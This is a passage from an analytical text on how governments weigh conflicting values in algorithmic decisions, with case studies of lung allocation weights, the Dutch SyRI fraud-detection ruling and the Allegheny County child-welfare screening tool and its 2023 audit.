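Kidneys were supposed to get a similar score. By January 2025 the kidney committee had chosen factors and scales and had a set of optimised weights, which Temple presented for comment in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). HRSA then reviewed out-of-sequence allocation and told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had fixed that problem. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that a working group had drafted a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, which officials and the Board were reviewing in January 2026. Kidney patients remain under the older system of classes.

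The pause makes sense if staff often ignore the list, since more careful weights won't help the patients they skip. But it leaves in place the hard boundaries that continuous distribution was meant to remove.

### Ranking when most people get nothing

Weights determine people's order on a list, and help goes to those at the top until it runs out. The lung score adds up many values and ranks patients strictly by the total, so a small difference in points can determine who gets the organ.

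Moon and Guha use shelter data from a large North American city to show how scarcity can magnify a difference between groups. If the city had permanent housing for only 5% of the people in its shelters and offered it to families before single adults, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get housing, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, because refugee claimants are more likely to be in families. An official might see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone waiting for a home might see that refugee claimants have a 26% better chance. If the city instead reserved 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, that advantage would fall to 13%.

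The difference between two groups' chances of getting help and the ratio between them can also change differently as budgets change. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. Adding one percentage point to both rates leaves the difference at 39 points but cuts the ratio to about 20. An agency should therefore publish both figures, particularly when it has very little to give out.

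Neither figure shows whether the ranking is fair. If families need housing more urgently, giving them more of it may be right even though refugees benefit. Moon and Guha chose their 70% and 30% shares arbitrarily and modelled a single round of allocation, whereas lung patients may receive many offers over time. But their example shows that an agency can't judge weights from the formula alone and has to calculate who would get help with the number of places it has.

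### Moral choices in decimals

Critics of weighting object that it hides moral choices behind precise figures. The lung score now gives a child 18.89 points, but nobody chose that number. It resulted when the Board raised the weight on distance, which automatically reduced the other weights. The precision can also mislead. In the consultation on kidneys, one participant asked whether small differences in score are meaningful and whether the network should group similar patients together, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). Grouping would avoid false precision, but it would also bring back hard boundaries.

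UNOS, the contractor that helped develop the score, wanted a model to separate clinical decisions from ethical ones. In principle, doctors would estimate how long Maria might live and the public would decide how much that should count. But someone also has to choose the shape of each scale, and the steeper distance curve shows that this choice can matter as much as the weight.

People's stated weights also depend on how they are asked, and asking how important distance is makes little sense without saying how much distance. The 81% weight for distance in the old rules came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, a journey that may be impossible for a lung. Over shorter distances the weight was far lower, although distance still counted most. So the contrast with the 10% in the public exercise exaggerates how far people disagreed with the old rules.

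The public exercise had a similar problem with survival. Participants weighed the chance of living for one year after a transplant, and some said they would have answered differently about a longer period. The committee later switched to five years, which was probably a better measure, but the public's 19% was for one-year survival. It would be more reliable to show people pairs of patients like Maria and Paul, ask who should get the lungs, and check whether the weights reproduce their choices.

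The most serious objection, which also applies to direct trade-offs, is that some values shouldn't be traded at all. Paul's nearby hospital makes up for Maria's greater danger. Many people would find that wrong unless transporting the lungs farther could damage them. An agency can protect such values by setting minimum levels for them before it adds up any points.

The Final Rule lets location count only as a means to aims such as avoiding waste, and doesn't treat living near a donor as a merit. The right weight for distance therefore depends heavily on evidence. If short journeys save many lungs, 15% may be too low, and if better preservation has made long journeys safe, it may be too high. The simulations showed that the new weight would shorten journeys, but not that it would save more lungs or stop staff from skipping patients.

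### Publishing and revising the weights

Supporters of weighting can reply that every allocation system makes these trade-offs, and that a published formula lets people see and dispute them. This reply is strong because few people could have said how much the old classes valued distance until researchers analysed them, whereas anyone can calculate how the 2026 change affects Maria. Valapour adds that because the score has separate parts, each weight can be adjusted as the transplant community's values change. The correction for type O patients within six months of launch suggests that such adjustments can happen quickly.

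The same ease of revision also allows hasty changes. The committee spent years on the first set of weights, with public comments and two rounds of simulations, and the Board changed them within days of the committee advising against it. The Lung Transplant Foundation (a patient group) and an international society of heart and lung specialists object to the lack of evidence and the use of the emergency procedure. The change will lapse twelve months after it took effect unless the Board considers the public's comments and then adopts, amends or replaces it. Patients can contest the weights in the meantime, but those who have lost their place in line may not live that long.

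## Settling conflicts through procedures, burdens of proof and earlier cases

Numerical weights only work if someone is prepared to decide how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. Governments often manage without deciding this. Thacher and Rein (2004), in *Managing Value Conflict in Public Policy*, describe three other ways officials handle conflicting values. They may emphasise one value for a while and then another (cycling). They may make a different organisation responsible for each value, with a "firewall" between them. Or they may compare the current case with similar past cases (an old method called casuistry). Thacher and Rein argue that each of these can be rational in some institutions, even when nobody can measure the values on a common scale.

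Rodriguez and colleagues briefly mention this work as a possible source for the method of adjudication that their framework lacks. It supplies only part of what is missing, because Thacher and Rein mainly explain how governments keep working when values conflict, and a family under investigation is also owed a reason. A county could cycle between two values for years, or divide them between two offices, without ever giving the family one.

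### Six strategies

Stewart (2009), in *Public Policy Values*, observes that many administrative routines in effect avoid value conflicts that would otherwise paralyse officials. She added hybridisation, incrementalism and bias to Thacher and Rein's three strategies. De Graaf reviewed research on all six in *Value-Based Governance* (2025), and the table summarises his account. The hotline examples are invented.

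| Strategy | What officials do | Hotline example | Possible advantage | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Emphasise one value, then another | Decide each year which error to reduce next | Work doesn't stall, and staff can concentrate | Improving on one value may mean getting worse on the other |
| Firewalls | Give each value to a separate body | Keep health records out of the hotline's tool | Every value has a committed defender | The bodies learn little from each other |
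| Casuistry | Compare similar cases | Build a library of decided calls | The decision can fit the case | It takes time and puts pressure on staff |
| Hybridisation | Add a policy with new values to an old one | Show a family's strengths beside its risk score | Staff may find new solutions | Staff get little guidance on combining the two |
| Incrementalism | Shift the emphasis in small steps | Raise the cut-off by one point a year | Fewer people object | Staff who disagree can keep their old habits |
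| Bias | Choose one value over the others | Judge the tool only by how many endangered children it misses | Everyone knows what to expect | Other values suffer, sometimes disastrously |

De Graaf calls these advantages and disadvantages "possible", and his review doesn't measure how often each occurs. A design team can use the list to anticipate problems, but not to prove that one strategy works better than another.

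His main example of bias is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. After a gang organised false benefit claims, politicians demanded strictness. Under a law in force from 2014, parents who made any mistake had to repay the whole benefit, with no exception for hardship. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Software flagged some of these parents, and the officials who reviewed the flags rarely corrected them.

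In September 2014 a manager in the tax authority sent colleagues files on families for whom the policy had led to "painful outcomes". The team leader asked for legal advice, and the lawyers replied that everything complied with the law. A designer who checked the software only against the rules in force would have reached the same conclusion. Putting one value first had made everyone's duties clear but left staff with no accepted way to act on any other value.

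### Should the hotline see a mother's treatment records?

Suppose the mother in the hotline case is a patient at a public mental health clinic, and the county could let the hotline's tool read the clinic's records. The records might show that she has stopped attending, which could matter for her son's safety. But if parents learn that the hotline can read their records, some will avoid treatment, and their children may be worse off. The county therefore has to settle a conflict between child safety and the family's privacy.

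A firewall is the easiest strategy to build. The clinic keeps its records in a database that the tool can't read, and its staff call the hotline only if they think a child is in danger. The designers also need to check whether the tool can infer who attends the clinic from its other inputs, which might include disability benefits and travel passes for patients. An auditor could train a second model to predict attendance from those inputs. If that model did much better than guessing, the designers would have to remove some of the inputs.

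The firewall fails when only a combination of facts reveals the danger. The screener knows that the boy had no dinner, and a nurse knows that his mother has missed three appointments. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so the screener and the nurse don't contact each other. The county could appoint someone to look at both sets of records, but that person would have to weigh safety against privacy, which is the decision the firewall was meant to avoid. De Graaf notes that some values are too closely connected to separate. For example, the public wants police officers to think about liberty while fighting crime, and wouldn't be satisfied if a different department did so instead.

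With cycling, the county could let the tool read the records for a year and then reconsider. The designers would make access expire unless an official renews it and publishes her reasons. Before deciding, she would check how many endangered children the records had helped to find and whether fewer parents were attending the clinic. UrbanSim's designers used periodic reviews to keep a fixed commitment, whereas this review could change the balance between the two values.

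Cycling suits this conflict badly because the county can't reverse both kinds of harm equally fast. It can switch off access in an afternoon, but parents who no longer trust the clinic may stay away for years. A year may also be too short to show whether the records help. If the tool found 8 of 10 endangered children with the records and 7 of 10 without them, the difference could easily be due to chance. The county would also have to retrain and retest the model each time it changed the inputs.

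A fixed review date at least lets the county decide calmly. Otherwise it may restore access after a child dies and remove it after a newspaper reports that a mother has given up treatment. De Graaf describes a similar cycle in welfare, where an efficient system ignores people's circumstances until there is a scandal. Officials then pay more attention to individuals until the cost leads them to prioritize efficiency again.

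### A library of decided cases

Casuistry would let the screener request the records in some cases but not others. To guide her, the county could keep a searchable library of past decisions, with the facts, the reasons, the official responsible and what happened later. Suppose it contains these two entries:

- **Records opened:** The child was four months old. His father, the only adult at home, had missed a month of appointments. The baby depended entirely on him and nobody else saw the baby regularly.
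- **Records not opened:** The child was nine. Her mother had missed one appointment, but a grandmother lived with them and teachers saw the girl every day.

The boy is seven, sees his teacher every day and also lives with his grandmother, so his case looks more like the second. The comparison also prompts the screener to ask, before she requests anyone's medical records, why he had no dinner if his grandmother was there.

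A risk model also learns from past cases, but it doesn't learn why officials decided them that way. The library records their reasons, so the mother's lawyer can argue that a reason was bad or doesn't apply to her. Spicer (2009) argues in *Value Conflict and Legal Reasoning in Public Administration* that legal reasoning can help administrators with value conflicts. Overruling is one legal practice worth copying. If an old decision turns out to be prejudiced, a senior official should be able to mark it as overruled and explain why, so that screeners stop following it.

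The method is slow, though, and a screener can't read ten old cases while a teacher waits on the phone. De Graaf also warns that the facts staff need may be scattered among many people and soon out of date. Software could find similar cases quickly, but its designers would have to decide what counts as similar. If it matched families by neighbourhood or use of benefits, a poor family might be treated like other poor families even if their children's situations had little in common. The library would also help little with a new kind of case.

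The county could combine the strategies by keeping the firewall as the default, letting a supervisor open the records when the reasons in an earlier case support it, and reviewing the arrangement every year. It would still need a rule for cases where the evidence is too weak to show which course is better.

### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. When the evidence is too weak to prove either side's claim, the records stay closed if the county has to show that opening them is necessary, but the supervisor reads them if the mother has to show that opening them would be harmful.

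A standard of proof also implies a judgment about which error is worse. Suppose the county may remove a child only if serious danger is more likely than not. By the earlier formula for the cut-off, this 50% standard implies that a needless removal is as bad as missing a child in serious danger. A 75% standard implies that a needless removal is three times as bad. The county can set a much lower standard for a phone call to the family, because a needless call does little harm.

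Rodriguez and colleagues place the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a tool's output is "the least harmful course of action". They add that the proof should be public and in plain language. A comparison of what happens to families under different courses of action would be the most useful evidence.

Suppose 2,000 families have middling scores, and screeners think either an investigation or an offer of support would be acceptable. The county picks 1,000 at random to investigate and offers support to the other 1,000. Over the next two years, 20 children in the first group and 22 in the second suffer serious harm.

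Investigations look slightly safer, but the trial is too small to establish this. For every 1,000 families, offering support instead of investigating could plausibly lead to anything from 11 fewer harmed children to 15 more. The county should therefore offer support if the developer has to prove that investigations do less harm, but investigate if advocates of support have to prove that it is at least as safe. The trial also leaves out the distress that investigations cause, so the county would need to measure that before calling either course the least harmful.

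No tool could meet the guideline if it were taken literally. Like the guideline on leaving people better off, it covers every decision, but a trial can only show average effects. It also requires a comparison with every other possible course of action, including ones nobody has thought of. A score isn't itself a course of action, and the harm depends heavily on how the investigator behaves, which the developer doesn't control.

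A strict burden of proof could also keep a bad system in place when a better one is available. If the tool fails the test, screeners go back to deciding without it, even though nobody has proved that their own decisions are the least harmful.

A more realistic rule would put the burden of proof on the agency, which controls both the tool and the response. The agency would have to stop using the tool unless it could show, within a fixed period, that the tool and the response together do less harm on average than its current practice and at least one milder alternative. Some tools might pass this test, though a small county would probably need to run the trial jointly with other counties.

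### Proportionality and SyRI

European courts often settle conflicts between a public aim and an individual right by asking whether the intrusion on the right is proportionate. Broadly, the intrusion must serve a legitimate aim and be necessary for it, no milder measure should be able to achieve that aim, and the benefit must justify the harm. The Hague District Court (2020) applied this reasoning to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Civil society groups had challenged the system under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

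To use SyRI, two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister for social affairs to run a project. A foundation combined their files, replaced names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. The model awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less probable signs. If the total for a person or company passed the cut-off, the foundation restored the names and sent the data to government analysts, who decided whom to name in a risk report. Being named meant that the person or company was worth investigating.

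The court accepted the aim of fighting welfare fraud, which takes public money and weakens support for the welfare system. The state had estimated this fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The groups objected that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court replied that the state could show a pressing need for the system without first proving that it worked. That is a much lighter burden than the one Rodriguez and colleagues would place on developers. Judges have good reason to give a legislature some leeway, but a design team shouldn't give itself that leeway, because a system that catches nobody can't justify any intrusion.

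SyRI intruded considerably on people's privacy. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts, pensions, education and health insurance, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that the law left out. A risk report could stay on file for two years, and the authorities had no duty to tell the person about it. The court held that the report significantly affected the person's private life, even though it wasn't a legal decision. The judges also thought it plausible that people become less willing to share their data when they don't trust that it is well protected. The county has the same worry about parents and the clinic.

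SyRI's main problem was that outsiders couldn't check it. The state refused to reveal the risk model or the signs it looked for, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't verify the state's description of SyRI as a simple decision tree, or see how officials had validated the model. It also couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented SyRI from linking fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. This risk was serious because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. In effect, the state bore the burden of proof on these points and couldn't meet it without revealing some of what it had kept secret.

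SyRI's safeguards also show a weakness of firewalls. Each public body had to check that a project needed the data it supplied. The court held that these separate checks didn't amount to a review of the combined intrusion, and the law didn't require an independent body to do such a review beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and he didn't have to follow its advice.

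The court used casuistry too. The state cited earlier judgments that had allowed officials to link files when choosing whom to inspect. The court replied that those cases involved a limited set of data and profiles based on objective criteria, whereas SyRI could use a huge range of data and outsiders could not examine its criteria. Officials using a county's library of decided cases should likewise follow an earlier decision only if the reasons for it still apply, even when the cases look alike.

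On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represented. It left the general power to exchange data in place and refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards to compensate for it. A partly secret system with strong independent review might therefore have passed.

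According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, parliament approved the SyRI law without any meaningful debate, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it. Designers therefore had less reason to defer to the law than to a properly debated statute.

If the county applied the same test to the clinic's records, it would first have to look for a less intrusive measure. The screener could ask the mother for permission, or ask the clinic only whether she still attends. If this approach found nearly as many endangered children, letting the tool read every parent's file would be disproportionate. If it found far fewer, someone would have to decide how many more children the tool must find to justify reading the files, and the SyRI judgment gives no figure.

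## Value choices inside the Allegheny child welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare hotline's tool uses records from behavioural health services, which include mental health and addiction treatment. The county has published detailed reports on the tool and has given outside researchers data and the model's weights. The researchers could therefore work out which values the designers had favoured, including in choices that looked purely technical.

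### From the call to the score

The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers only the remaining calls, which the county may investigate or dismiss. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 10,000 of these calls in 2016 and noted that some reflect poverty, not abuse. The teacher's call about the boy who had no dinner would probably have been one of them.

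After the screener enters everyone's names, the tool looks them up in the county's data warehouse. For each child, it estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

The estimates come from calls made between 2010 and 2014. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe how they built the second version. They started with 82,211 records, each covering one child on one call, but used only the 45,801 from calls that staff had investigated. The training data therefore excluded families whom screeners had decided not to investigate, though the model now scores similar families. Each record had 451 facts about the child, the family and the alleged abuser, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records.

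The developers compared four methods by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a child whom a judge later removed from home than to a child who stayed. Guessing gets 50%. A random forest got 76.3%, and a simpler method, the lasso, got almost the same, 76.0%. The lasso is a form of regression that ignores facts that add little, and it kept 126 of the 451. The developers chose it partly because a plain list of weights is easier to install and check.

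The tool then converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the child records in the developers' test data, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5%. Judges later removed only about half of the children who scored 20. A 2018 study co-written by Vaithianathan called the choice of twenty equal bands "not a principled decision".

A call about several children gets the highest score of any child on it. As of 2024, the screener saw one of three things:

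| Highest score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Don't investigate |
| Anything else | The score | None |

With a score of 17, the boy's family would have no default, but one more point would put them under the high-risk protocol. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, but the 2019 rules required them to give written reasons for not investigating a high-risk call. The investigator never sees the score.

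In the developers' test data, the high-risk rule flagged 24% of calls. These included just over half of all the calls that led to a child's removal from home, but fewer than half of the flagged calls led to a removal. Flagging a call that didn't lead to a removal wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the county may have helped the family enough to keep the child at home.

The county has also changed which calls the low-risk protocol covers. In 2019 the protocol applied only if every child was at least 12 and no score was above 10, which was true of about 4% of calls. The later version lowered the age threshold to 7. This is a small change in the code, but it means that a call about an eight-year-old can now start with a presumption against visiting her.

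### What the score predicts

The first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again after a screener had dismissed the first call. The screener saw whichever score was higher.

Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the model that predicted repeat calls from the second version of the tool. One reason was that parents fighting over custody can generate many calls about the same complaint. Racial disproportion was also greatest at the reporting stage, so predicting future reports overrepresented Black children. Screeners found the model's high scores less convincing, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that it added nothing useful. Dropping it was a choice about values as well as statistics, and the developers publicly gave good reasons for it.

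Removal is a better sign of serious danger than another phone call, but it is still a decision by an agency and a court. To check that the scores also reflected harm, the developers matched them with records from the local children's hospital. A child's odds of a hospital visit for any injury were 1.7 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls, and the odds for injuries classed as abusive were about 1.5 times as high. Both links were weaker for Black children.

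As a control, the developers looked at cancer, which abuse doesn't cause. They saw no strong link between cancer and the score, and took this as a sign that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who weren't Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk call, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. Children who see doctors often may simply have more records of every kind. The hospital data support a link between the score and harm, but they don't show that the score measures abuse alone.

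The county still uses the tool, and its website describes the outcome more loosely. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", while an older page from the department refers to "future involvement in child welfare". Neither phrase means removal, since a child can suffer serious harm that nobody discovers, and a family can be involved with the agency for years without a removal. A supervisor who relied on the website would read more into a score of 18 than the model can support.

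### The 2023 audit

Gerchick and colleagues audited the tool in a study that the ACLU published in 2023. They used anonymised county records that closely matched the data behind the second version, with about 800 variables on each family. They also had the weights for several versions and three months of live scores from early 2021. Most of their analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1. The county had moved to a third version by the time they published, but they believed several of the same design choices still shaped it. They asked the county for comments twice and had received none by publication.

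The auditors used the developers' own measures, including AUC and false positive rates, without accepting them as tests of fairness. A high score can lead to an investigation and then to a removal, so the tool influences the outcome used to judge it. The auditors also calculated a cross-group AUC, which compares removed children in one racial group with children in the other who stayed at home. The tool did significantly worse for Black people on that measure.

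"The Devil is in the Details" examines three choices that developers tend to treat as technical: giving a household one score, using jail and health records, and using facts that a family can never change.

### One score for the whole family

The audit describes an invented family with three children. The five-year-old scores 5, the ten-year-old scores 10 and the fifteen-year-old scores 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. Under its actual rule, the fifteen-year-old's score of 18 puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol, and the screener isn't shown the score or told which child it belongs to.

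On the county's test data, this rule would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The audit counts a household as Black if the county recorded at least one person on the call as Black. When each child kept a separate score, the two groups had similar distributions except at the very top and bottom. Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children, so family size doesn't explain the gap.

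Simple arithmetic shows why one score per household pushes scores up. Only 15% of individual child records score 18 or more. If three children's scores were independent of one another, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be:

1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

Siblings share parents and therefore many of the same records, so the real figure is lower. Still, a score of 18 is much less unusual for a large family than for a single child.

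The county can reasonably defend using the highest score. Its staff had to assess every child on a call long before the tool existed, and its documents call the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". The chance that a judge removes at least one of the three children also can't be lower than the chance for the fifteen-year-old alone, so the highest score doesn't exaggerate the risk that a child will be removed from the home. But the scale is misleading because it ranks a whole household against individual children.

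The county could fix this by ranking households against other households and showing the screener each child's score. She might then notice that the high score belonged to a teenager whose truancy was unrelated to the call. The developers also need to test the tool the way staff use it. Their reports mostly compared individual scores with individual outcomes, and the auditors found that the tool often looked best that way. When measured by household, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps.

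### Jail, probation and clinic records

A 2018 evaluation listed making decisions "based on as much information as possible" among the county's aims. To test how much the additional information helped, the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, and the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Out of 1,000 pairs of one removed child and one who stayed at home, the retrained model would rank about two fewer correctly.

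The same records had a much larger effect on some families. In 27% of Black households, someone had been on juvenile probation at some point, compared with 9% of other households. Leaving the records out would have cut the share of affected families labelled high-risk by more than 10%.

Version 2.1 used three facts about behavioural health: whether the child had any treatment history, whether the alleged abuser had one, and how many days had passed since a parent last used a service. The auditors found pairs of people whose records differed only in whether the alleged abuser had a treatment history. Records with that history scored up to three points higher. Three points could raise a family's score from 15, which does not trigger a default investigation, to 18, which does. Retraining the tool without the health records barely changed its AUC.

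So the county can't justify these records simply by saying that they make the tool more accurate. It could argue that AUC is the wrong test, because AUC averages over every possible cut-off, while the county acts mainly at a score of 18. Two models with the same AUC can flag different families. If the health records helped the tool give even a few more endangered children a score above 18, they might be worth having. The county could settle this by publishing how many children who were removed from their homes score above the cut-off with and without the health records, and how many other families each version flags.

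Removing the health records might not remove the whole penalty for treatment either. The auditors note that other inputs could carry the same information, since eligibility for some public benefits can indicate a disability.

### Facts that never expire

Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation, or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who once spent a night in jail will always be recorded as having been there, whatever the charge and even if they were never convicted.

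In the audit's data, the jail marker applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. At least one public benefit marker applied to 97% of Black households and 80% of others, although the second version left out some benefit records. A marker that applies to nearly everyone is of little use for predicting who is in danger.

These markers also interact with the highest-score rule, because a larger household is more likely to include someone with a record. Among calls with records for at least five people, the high-risk rule would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households. Retraining without the permanent markers barely reduced predictive accuracy, with the AUC again falling by only 0.002, but it left most of the racial gap, which shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

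The audit's list of permanent facts is also incomplete. Vaithianathan and colleagues' published list of inputs for the second version includes the mother's education when the child was born, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth. The county had dropped its public benefit records from this version because their format had changed, but the Medicaid input still identified many poor families. The published list doesn't include weights, so readers can't tell from it which of these facts raise a score, though the county supplies the weights on request.

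Families have little basis for challenging their scores. They may not know that the tool exists, and screeners can't explain a score because they don't see the exact values behind it.

The auditors object that the county imposed this burden "quietly", by encoding membership in a database as a 1 or a 0. The county held community meetings, commissioned an ethical review and published its methods, but few people at a public meeting could have foreseen how a particular column of data would affect a particular family. A rule in the screeners' manual to treat any parent who had ever been in jail as riskier for life would have been much easier to notice and oppose.

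Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do "technical" design choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, take this argument further for criminal justice tools. They argue that developers' choices can create constitutional dangers by making abuses of power more likely and injustices larger, and that developers routinely overlook the principles of public law. They want developers to work closely with public lawyers throughout. A lawyer might have asked why a night in jail should count permanently, well before the developers calculated an AUC.

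### The county's case

The county gives three aims for the tool: missing fewer children who may later be maltreated, making fewer intrusive visits where the risk is low, and getting screeners to use data more consistently. The county's older web page mentions only "the singular goal of improving child safety". A county with only that goal would have no reason to limit needless investigations.

Before 2016 the county had no screening tool. Screeners were supposed to review a family's records before each decision, but they couldn't get through all the records. The county reports that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk calls and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That is a serious criticism of the old system, although "risk" here seems to mean the model's own estimate, so the criticism partly assumes that the model is right. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive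 Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) credits the tool and the policies around it with modest improvements.

Dare and Gambrill (2017) give the fullest moral defence of the tool in *Ethical Analysis*, a review that the county commissioned. They argue that the ethics of a tool must always be judged against the alternatives, because screeners will make mistakes with or without a score. In their view, predictive models make fewer errors than experienced professionals or paper checklists, and the models' error rates are easier to see and correct. The county's website likewise gives improved accuracy as a main reason the review found the tool ethically appropriate.

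Choosing a less accurate tool when a more accurate one is available means accepting more missed children, more needless visits or both. Anyone who rejects the tool should have to say why screeners working alone would treat families better. But this argument compares the tool with having no tool. The audit compares it with a nearly identical tool that leaves out some of the records. That second comparison also matters by Dare and Gambrill's own standard. If two versions are almost equally accurate and one leaves out a parent's psychiatric treatment, accuracy gives the county very little reason to prefer the more intrusive one.

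The argument also depends on which outcome the tool predicts accurately, because a model that predicted removals perfectly would reproduce any bias in past removals. Dare and Gambrill compare this danger with policing, where software may send officers to search young Black men because officers searched them before. They think child welfare is different because a high score leads to a home visit, which can correct the score and bring help. That reply works only if families experience the visit as help, which Rodriguez and colleagues would dispute.

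Dare and Gambrill accept that parents often can't meaningfully consent to this use of their records, particularly if they had to supply the information to get a service. They think the call itself gives the county some grounds to look. They add that the tool may only be a faster way of doing what the county already allowed, provided that a diligent screener could have found the same information. This test is sensible but odd for a model with 126 weighted facts, because a screener might well have found a father's old jail record but could not have worked out how much it should count.

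Their approval also came with conditions. Staff would need training to understand that a high score is only a prediction. Help for families would have to be supportive, effective and properly funded, and the county would have to keep monitoring the tool. They also wanted rules on using information about people who weren't the main concern of a call. Such rules matter when, for example, a call is about a young girl but the screen attributes her teenage brother's score of 18 to the household.

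### A thought experiment with New York's principles

Suppose Allegheny County had to follow the principles and guidelines that Rodriguez and colleagues drew from New York's rules. Pennsylvania has its own rules, but this thought experiment shows how much the guidelines can settle about a real tool.

| Choice in the Allegheny tool | Reason to exclude it | Reason to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the household | Each row of data is an independent person | The tool must protect the most vulnerable child |
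| Jail and behavioural health records | The developer must prove that the output is the least harmful course | No guideline bars a source of data |
| Facts that never change | A person's future depends on the present, not the past | Accountability lets a parent's past failures count |

The permanent markers are the easiest inputs to exclude. They tie a family's future to its past about as firmly as a single input can. Excluding them would still leave some history in the tool, because the second version also used facts with time limits, such as months in jail during the past year and reports during the past 90 days.

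Taken literally, though, the same guideline would also exclude those facts, and most of the model with them. A defender of the markers could reply that the guideline only forbids letting the past *dictate* the future, and that a few points out of 20 don't dictate anything. New York's rule on parental obligations would help the defender only a little, because failing to meet specific parental duties is very different from having once qualified for food benefits.

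The developer would bear the burden of showing that a tool with the jail and health records does less harm than one without them. A difference of 0.002 in AUC is poor evidence of that, so the county would leave the records out until the developer had better evidence.

The guidelines also conflict over whether the tool should use data about a parent's treatment. The number of days since a parent last saw a therapist is arguably a fact about the present, so the guideline that favours present facts might allow it. But if parents avoid treatment to keep their scores down, the principle of well-being is a reason to leave that number out.

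The guidelines don't settle how to score a household whose three children score 5, 10 and 18. Treating each child as an independent person suggests three separate scores. Protecting the most vulnerable child suggests acting on the 18, and the principle on relationships of care is a reason to consider siblings together. Showing all three scores would respect each of these ideas, but the county would still need a rule for when the family gets a visit. Allegheny's own requirement to assess every child on a call is more useful here than anything from New York, because it at least establishes that the teenager's situation is relevant.

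The first guideline challenges the Allegheny tool's purpose, which is more basic than any of the three choices. The guideline defines the best outcome as part of a process that strengthens a child's safe relationships, while the tool estimates how likely a court is to remove a child from home. A county could use those estimates to support families before a court gets involved, but hotline staff use them to decide whom to investigate.

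### Hello Baby

Allegheny County also uses prediction to offer support. Its Hello Baby programme is for parents of newborns, and a risk model uses the county's linked data to find the families with the greatest need, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Children, Youth and Families*. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider shift towards preventive tools with lower stakes, after critics pointed to the serious consequences of errors in early tools for predicting maltreatment.

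The same mistake does much less damage in such a programme. If it wrongly flagged 18 safe families, as the low cut-off did in the earlier hotline example, those families would be offered help that they may not need and can turn down.

This changes the cut-off too. Suppose missing a family that needs support is 100 times as bad as making a needless offer. By the earlier formula, the county should make the offer once the risk reaches about 1%, compared with about 9% for an investigation under the ten-to-one ratio. In practice, the number of places in the programme will probably limit how many families get an offer.

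The objection to using people's records without consent is stronger for a programme for new parents. Dare and Gambrill defended the practice partly on the grounds that somebody had called about a child. They contrasted this with scoring every child at birth, when the county has no independent reason to set consent aside. A programme for new parents can't rely on a call, so it needs another justification, such as asking parents before using their records.

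For mistakes to do little harm, families must also be able to accept or refuse help without risking a report to the hotline. Accepting help carries that risk if the person who brings the nappies must report suspected neglect. Refusing carries it too if staff treat a refusal as a warning sign. The county could prevent the second problem by keeping refusals out of the screening tool's data. But if home visitors have a legal duty to report, the county would have to tell parents so before they accept.

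## Testing the tool and watching how staff use it

To show that a tool meets its requirements, an agency has to test it on past data, try it in a live pilot and keep monitoring it after launch. Allegheny's developers could learn a lot about their tool from old records, but they couldn't use those records to find out what a screener would do after seeing a score or whether the tool would still work five years later.

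### Past data, pilots and monitoring

To test a model on past data, developers set aside some old cases, score them with the model and compare the scores with what happened. The test is inexpensive, and a bad model harms nobody during it. It can also cover tens of thousands of cases, enough to compare error rates between groups. But an agency usually knows the outcome only for people it investigated, and the staff who handled the old cases never saw a score, so the test can't show how staff would use one.

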